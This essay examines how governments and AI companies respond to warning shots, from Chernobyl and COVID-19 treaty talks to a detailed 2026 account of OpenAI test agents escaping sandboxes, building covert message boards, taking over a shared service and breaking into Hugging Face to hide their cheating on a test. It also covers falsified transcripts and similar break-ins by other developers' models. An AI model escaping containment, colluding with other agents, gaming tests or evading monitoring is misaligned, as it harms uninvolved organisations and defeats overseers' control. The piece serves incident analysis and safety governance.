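An outbreak of 100 infections on February 1 can grow to about 15,000 by March 1. People reach hospital only some time after they catch the virus, so if a government waits until hospitals are full, the outbreak is already several times larger than when those patients were infected.

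GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) attributes part of governments' delay in responding to COVID-19 to uncertainty about how the virus spread and which policies would work, and part to a failure to recognize that the outbreak had already crossed a threshold. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because some governments acted on the same information. Taiwan started checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Being an island helped, but Taiwan had also suffered badly from SARS, a related virus, in 2003. South Korea had struggled with another related virus in 2015, and had since changed its rules so that it could approve new tests quickly. Both governments had learned from smaller outbreaks that did not hit most other countries hard.

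The WHO estimates that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic, nearly three times the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries reported.

### What has changed since COVID-19

After COVID-19, governments amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks. The 2024 amendments created a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency" and took effect in September 2025, although the United States rejected them. In May 2025 the WHO's members also adopted a new Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding. But countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

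Under the annex, a country that found a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, countries would get access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies developed from this material. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

Many poorer countries don't trust this bargain. In 2021 rich countries bought up most of the early vaccine supply. African governments now insist that the duty to share benefits must be as strong as the duty to share pathogens (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). They want countries or regions to keep control of the samples and data, and to release them only to manufacturers that have signed a contract with the WHO. Some negotiators reply that manufacturers may be able to get the genetic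 sequences elsewhere.

Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced an agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The original deadline was May 2026. In September, one of the agreement's architects warned about the dangers of delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). But a few delegations in that month's talks saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). The latest round, in November, went better, and one of the chairs spoke of considerable progress. Members reaffirmed the new target of May 2027 in the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

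The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, announced in January 2025 that it was leaving the WHO, so even a finished agreement would have a large gap.

Rules on risky pathogen research have changed too, mainly within individual countries. Scientists sometimes make a virus more contagious or deadly to study it, and an accident or theft could then start a pandemic. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan, but suspicion of a laboratory leak drew attention to this work. A stricter American policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, to suspend the most dangerous federally funded research until they had done so, and to stop paying for such research in countries such as China. The order has little direct effect on research funded by other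 governments or private companies.

### Five conditions for an agreement

Writers on AI governance have looked at cases like these to find out when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. They propose five conditions, and think that success depends on having them in place before the crisis:

1. An international institution already exists, with technical expertise and enough trust to bring governments together.
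2. The cause is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The interests of the most important governments are aligned.
5. A workable solution is available.

The table applies them to the three nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and COVID-19. Some of the entries are debatable.

| | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Solution ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
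| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Voluntary guidelines |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Source yes, mechanism no | Yes | Yes, on notification and aid | Yes, on notification and aid | Two treaties in five months |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not when governments signed | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Binding cuts in two years |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Very little | No | Yes, but costly | Non-binding declaration |
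| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Amended regulations; new treaty not in force |

Clear attribution does little to explain how governments responded. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole, while everyone knew where the Three Mile Island and Fukushima accidents had happened and broadly why. Chernobyl is a mixed case. Nobody doubted where the fallout came from, but at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the explosion almost entirely on the operators and did not mention the fault in the control rods. The IAEA group found this account plausible and corrected it only in 1992, after learning that some of the alleged violations had broken no rule. A month after the meeting, governments adopted the two treaties with a partly wrong idea of what had caused the accident. That did little harm, because a country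 can warn its neighbours about fallout without knowing what went wrong in the reactor, though a treaty on reactor design would have needed the right explanation.

All five cases had an institution, so having one cannot explain why the results differed, though it may still be necessary. Without the IAEA, the Soviet Union and its Cold War rivals would have had to agree on who should host the talks before they could discuss a treaty, and they probably could not have finished one in five months.

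Harm across borders fits the five cases better. The two accidents that did little damage abroad led to no new binding rules, while the other three shocks led to at least some. But shared harm does not guarantee full agreement, because COVID-19 reached every country and still left governments arguing about what they owe each other.

Aligned interests match the results almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence because it is hard to tell whether governments' interests are aligned except by watching whether they agree. The condition is useful only if someone can judge it in advance, for example by looking at the burden a proposed rule would place on each country able to block it. American opposition after Fukushima was predictable in this way, because many American reactors were old. The Reagan administration's support for the ozone treaty would have been much harder to predict.

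The larger problem is the small number of cases. Five conditions that can each be present or absent combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of them. Several other sets of conditions could fit so little data equally well. The cases were also chosen partly because people often mention them in debates about AI, which favours famous successes and failures. A random sample of international shocks might include many that led to nothing and that few people remember.

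The pattern can also depend on what counts as a success. SARS killed fewer than 800 people, and in 2005 governments responded by rewriting the binding International Health Regulations. This was a failure if only new treaties count, but one of the best responses on record if other binding rules count too. Governments have also made treaties about dangers before any disaster, such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

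The five conditions are therefore a reasonable list of things that can go wrong, but they are not a sound basis for calculating the odds of an AI treaty. The paper that proposed them concludes that AI does poorly on several. If an AI system brought down a power grid, for example, investigators might struggle to tell whether the model, the company using it or an outside attacker was at fault. The leading countries are also rivals. The ozone case gives some reason for less pessimism about unclear causes, but less reassurance about rivalry, since no government in 1987 thought that giving up CFCs would mean losing a military advantage.

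The history supports preparing in advance more strongly than it supports any particular list of preparations. The notification guidelines and the Vienna Convention looked weak when governments agreed to them, because the guidelines weren't binding and the convention set no limits. Yet both saved months or years once a shock came. Governments could write similar guidelines for AI now, covering which incidents to report to one another and how quickly. But a warning after the Chernobyl explosion could still help neighbouring countries, for example by prompting them to keep contaminated food off the market. If people had already lost control of an AI system, other governments might be able to do very little, even if they were notified promptly.

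## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: signals missed inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models carrying out an entire break-in of an uninvolved organization's systems on their own.

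The damage was small. The agents took some private code and a limited amount of data, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that they had tampered with its public models. But people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. On August 26 OpenAI published a dated account of what its staff had noticed, so outsiders can trace how each warning got lost, though they have to rely mostly on the company's own version of events.

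### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It turns some safeguards off during the test because refusals would make the model look less capable than it is. To contain the risk, OpenAI runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed computer environment that is supposed to keep it off the internet.

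About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

The set-up had two weaknesses. All the sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and that service had a connection to the internet. Some of the tasks also seem to have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Task for task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up:

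(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The agents rarely gave up on a task, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something out of bounds.

### Late May: one team noticed

The trouble started during training, before the July tests. On May 12 an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the shared service, asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By May 26 agents had found a way to reach the internet through the service, partly by using information from the message board.

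Around then, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The news did not reach the people who could act on it. Nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for handling security incidents still did not know that the board existed.

OpenAI did not explain why in its report. The team may have seen too much similar behaviour to find it alarming. AI developers constantly deal with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and OpenAI says it is present in all current frontier models. If that is what happened, it would be an early stage of the normalization of deviance. But nobody outside the company can check, because OpenAI published almost nothing about what its employees were thinking. Mowshowitz (2026) made this omission one of his main complaints in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced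 Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

### The alerts of June 27 and July 5

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the shared service. The next day, a Saturday, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

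This time the warning reached people who could have acted on it, and they understood a good part of it, though they seem to have missed the takeover of the service. They did not think it serious enough to interrupt a test. The alert alone was weak evidence that anything had gone wrong, because a tool that looks for hacking will often go off while a company is testing how well its models hack. But the responders had also found agents doing things that were not part of the test, and a pause of a day or two would have done little harm.

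The agents kept control of the service for another eight days. Late on July 4, their activity overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI's monitoring raised a second alert on July 5, and responders now found an account and programs that the agents had installed. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator control and told the service's developer about the flaw. OpenAI then brought up a rebuilt copy, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

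OpenAI believed this second alert, but its response was too weak. The responders treated the problem as a software flaw and repaired that flaw. The flaw was what Barry Turner called a decoy, because it drew attention away from the larger problem that agents were looking for ways out of their sandboxes and helping one another find them. The research model had been in training while the message board and internet connection were available, so a clean copy of the service did not remove what the model might have learned from them.

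By July 5, three groups at OpenAI had each seen part of what was happening. One team saw the board and the internet access in late May. The June responders saw the board and the movement into the network, and the July responders saw the takeover. These observations came from related activity, so they were not independent warnings, but anyone who had all three would have known that the behaviour had lasted six weeks and was getting more serious.

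### The break-in

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, and by that evening they had a new message board. On July 10 they found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Between July 11 and 13 they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run programs on 41 of its servers, take full control of at least one, and download four private collections of code.

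METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. A few acted as organizers and gave the others assignments.

The agents were trying to avoid getting caught cheating. They had already found a way to cheat on the test, but believed that a second check would expose them, and they hoped that Hugging Face's computers held clues about how it worked. OpenAI was not using that check, so the agents could have handed in their cheated answers and received full marks.

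Many of the agents recognized that they were out of bounds. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning. Some refused to take part, including one that called it "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board, so this rate may not apply to all agents running on these models.

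Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was going on. The evidence was stated plainly in the agents' written reasoning, which nobody was reading. The company's system for checking such reasoning for signs of misbehaviour was not running on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

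OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack, either. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main organizers, stopped running at the same moment. METR and Redwood think some outside process probably shut them down, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

### How OpenAI found out

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. The company did not know whose system it was and had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

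This looks absurd in hindsight, because OpenAI had found its own agents breaking into its systems less than two weeks earlier. But the responders believed they had fixed that problem, and criminals or a foreign government were more familiar suspects. It is a good example of people interpreting a warning to fit what they already believe.

Some of OpenAI's agents had meanwhile turned back to its internal network. On July 19 they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and unusual activity that day set off a third alert. OpenAI began stopping the tests. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had cancelled two of those logins after the break-in, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI machine. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

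The July 19 alert came from activity that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI would probably have learned of its role in the attack from Hugging Face.

### The employees who had complained about monitoring

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed OpenAI executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. If this account is right, the executives heard the warning but gave priority to the release schedule.

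The employees complained specifically about missing monitoring during tests, and OpenAI later concluded that better monitoring during these tests would have caught the agents in time. That makes their story harder to discount, even though any large company receives many internal complaints and, after an accident, reporters find the people whose complaints came true.

*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (Reuters, 2026) reports that some staff had already told OpenAI's leaders and board that its security was too weak before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that several concluded management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. They were mainly worried about outsiders getting in, such as foreign governments, so their warnings did not point to this incident. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the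 New York Times article, OpenAI's spokesman responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spend a total of six days at its offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI agreed to the inquiry on certain terms:

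- It covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material dated from July 7 or later. The late-May sighting fell outside it.
- The investigators had seven agreed questions, nearly all about the agents and the test. They were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.
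- The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI had locked it away after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

In OpenAI's favour, the company invited the investigators back twice and gave them much more data than it had at first. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they marked in the text. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators admitted they had worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

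The evidence was hard to trust. There was far too much for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small experiments aimed at fooling the automatic scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that agents were trying to deceive people.

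METR and Redwood's report is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved after July 7, but it barely helps explain why a team's observation in May led to no action, or why the on-call staff let the run continue in June. Everything the public knows about those reasons comes from OpenAI or from reporters' sources.

### Was it a rare outlier?

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario", in which several unusual things happened together: impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that led agents away from their assignments. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, calls it a "warning shot" for the company and the world. An unlikely accident can be both if it exposes a general danger. But a company that sees an incident as a freak accident has less reason to change how it works.

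Some evidence supports the outlier view. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for its products, agents' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall to less than a hundredth of its previous level. Few customers would run thousands of unguarded agents for days on unsolvable hacking problems.

Most of the other evidence in OpenAI's own report points the other way, showing that the elements of the incident were common even if this particular combination was not. Impossible tasks had also appeared in training by accident, and agents had received rewards there for cheating and for tampering with their surroundings. Both behaviors became more common as training went on. Agents had also improvised ways to talk to one another, and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply.

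The number of agents matters too. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would ever think of leaving a note for others, and that each decides independently. Among 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Both numbers are invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents, and if one agent leaves a note, others can find and copy it. Behaviour that is very unlikely in any one agent can be almost certain to occur somewhere in an experiment of this size.

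In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, objects to treating the event as a story about AI because he sees a familiar security mistake. OpenAI connected supposedly isolated programs to a shared component with network access, although engineers have known for decades to expect a sandbox to fail and to build further barriers behind it. He is right that better isolation might well have prevented the break-in, and the missed alerts are harder to excuse because the remedy was well known. But poor isolation does not explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that many of them recognized as out of bounds, and they would carry that tendency into the next system with a weak barrier.

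Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, disagreed most strongly with the outlier view. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one people get.

### What OpenAI changed

By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, although it found one more version running on July 29. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tested new safeguards, and other research was slowly resuming. OpenAI said that this had been costly and had delayed its research. This was a substantial response to an incident that had done little harm, especially for a company under heavy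 competitive pressure.

OpenAI also isolated its sandboxes more strictly and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. It is training agents to stop and report when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents they have no reason to obey.

Of the changes, a new rule for severe alerts best fits the failures of May and June. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, someone would have needed a reason to let the June 27 run continue, which it did because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. NASA's managers reversed the same burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch.

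The rule may not last, since NASA kept waiving its own launch constraint over the shuttle's seals. After 50 false alerts, a tired responder may decide in two minutes that the 51st is also false. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the activity automatically, which would remove the temptation to dismiss them but would also stop a lot of harmless work.

OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have caught the agents also calls for some caution. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, and catching the same incident again is easier than catching a new one. Better monitoring would not have been enough on June 27, when the alert worked but people decided to carry on. OpenAI's promise to set out who must be told about an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it may therefore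 matter as much as the technology.

The admission of fault is slightly stronger in the August 26 blog post than in the technical report from the same day. The report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have".

### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to break out of their test environment.

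Anthropic still judged its models' behaviour misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal this behaviour.

On October 9 Anthropic reported more cases, this time of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Usually Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and apparently did no harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic described the overall impact of these cases as minimal, but suspended live internet access for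 all its internal tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to find out what their own systems had done. OpenAI took a week to recognize an attack by hundreds of agents, and did so only after the victim had announced it. A single false message on a police website is much easier to overlook, and nobody outside Anthropic was likely to trace it to its source.

Meta and Google also had incidents, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). METR's investigators say that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

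Four leading developers reported break-ins within a few months, so OpenAI's case was probably not a freak accident. It is less clear that such behaviour suddenly increased that summer, because companies may have searched their records more carefully after OpenAI disclosed its case and found incidents they would otherwise have missed. Comparing totals can mislead for the same reason. 杨 reports that OpenAI has had more than ten worrying incidents, the most of any company, but a company that searches harder or discloses more will also have a longer list.

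### No independent investigator

The public learned about the missed signals in stages. OpenAI's first announcement, on July 21, concerned the break-in. At a security conference on August 5, OpenAI staff revealed that agents had broken into the company's own systems weeks earlier (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026), and they traced the origins back to early May. The August 26 report added the late-May sighting and the June 27 advice to let the run continue. Some of this delay was unavoidable, because OpenAI was still working out what had happened. Dubach reasonably argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that correcting an account openly is better than changing it silently. But at each stage OpenAI decided what to investigate and what to publish.

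In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. It can demand records and question witnesses, and it neither runs nor regulates airlines. AI has no equivalent body. Nobody with powers like the Rogers Commission's has questioned the on-call staff who advised on June 27 that the run could continue, or asked who approved the July 7 restart and what that person knew.

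METR has proposed something between the two. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It says these researchers should be able to run the models involved and study their training data. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and their inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. METR has already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

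Voluntary access has advantages. METR and Redwood published 91 pages within seven weeks of the attack, while the Challenger commission took about four months. In AI, the models may have changed by the time a slower inquiry reports. Companies might also tell invited researchers things they would keep from an official body whose findings could end up in court. But a company can decline to invite anyone, and the investigators' worry about putting off the next company shows how this can affect even a careful report. An inquiry by invitation is also least likely to cover the company's own decisions, which is where most of the warnings got lost in this case.

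## AI companies' safety commitments under competition

If the New York Times' sources are right, OpenAI's executives put their release schedule ahead of closer monitoring. AI companies had foreseen this kind of pressure. From 2023, several published safety frameworks, which are rules for what safeguards to apply, or whether to halt, when AI reaches certain capabilities. A company that decides in advance how to respond to a warning should find it harder to talk itself out of acting when the warning comes.

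### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said the system required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up.

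The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution, in May 2025. Thiokol's engineers wanted the same burden of proof on the night before Challenger's launch, though these safeguards cost Anthropic much less than a halt would have.

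Anthropic had also been loosening some of the rules. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company doubled the maximum time between full assessments to six months. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. In May 2025, the month the stricter safeguards were activated, Anthropic decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. NASA's engineers also had reasons for each waiver, but Anthropic published its changes, so outsiders could object.

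### The February 2026 change

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. It gave three reasons. The evidence about dangerous capabilities had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. And one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

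An argument about competition was behind all three. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all of its leading competitors can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and it must match them. These commitments don't cover a close race against careless rivals, when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep. OpenBrain's Oversight Committee believes it is in such a race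 when it votes on Agent-4.

Anthropic conceded that no such race had yet forced it to act, but thought one likely enough to prepare for. Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than quietly breaking it later. But people make binding promises because they expect to be tempted, so a company that withdraws one when it sees the temptation coming gets little protection from having made it. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable.

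Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, must let outside experts review it. By the end of May it had revised the policy three more times.

### OpenAI's "critical" threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, "high" and "critical". A model would reach the critical level in hacking if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

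Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, after the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts thought OpenAI's models might have crossed this line. At the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had, and the evidence was ambiguous. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. But they had relied partly on exposed login details, and a few break-ins do not prove that a model can break into "many" well-defended systems. Anthropic had found the same ambiguity in its biological thresholds.

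OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in, so a company can respond to a warning without first deciding whether it has crossed a formal threshold. But outsiders can't hold a company to a voluntary pause, and the company can end it whenever it chooses.

OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly, and to check first that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Two of the leading developers have therefore made at least some of their precautions depend on each other's behaviour.

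### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is useful only if someone can tell whether its reasoning is sound. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It reasoned that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment it had failed to notice was very unlikely, and that if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other barriers would probably stop many of its attempts.

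In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

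This is limited reassurance, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. If limited capability is the main reason the models are safe, each more capable model weakens the case for safety, which then needs better safeguards or better evidence of alignment to support it.

The review was fairly light. METR's researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not remove anything, and the researchers did not change their conclusions. On October 15 Anthropic had announced a closer arrangement, in which six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's and the company would not be able to veto their reports.

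METR published the first results of this closer access on November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February, Anthropic had set its threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is only loosely comparable to that threshold, because the two figures may start from different baselines, METR did not attribute all of the speed-up to AI, and Anthropic had changed its threshold by August.

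Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable because publishing a faster way to build AI could worsen the danger under review. But competition makes a warning harder to verify as well as harder to act on. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

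### Companies ask to be slowed down

As the companies weakened their individual promises, they began asking for collective ones. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for developers to consider a coordinated and verifiable pause, warning that AI might soon be able to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Three days earlier, according to Dawn (2026), it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

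On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The statement said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

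The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause now but wanted the option of one later. According to Axios, the signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording.

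Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He said they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Coxon put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance above 10%. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

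These numbers are personal judgments, and there is no agreed way to check them. But they make it hard to argue that the warning never reached Anthropic or that nobody there believed it. Senior people at the company believed the warning and continued to build AI.

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) himself called for a slowdown and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that he thought a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that in six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet.

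He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
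3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can find ways to verify compliance.

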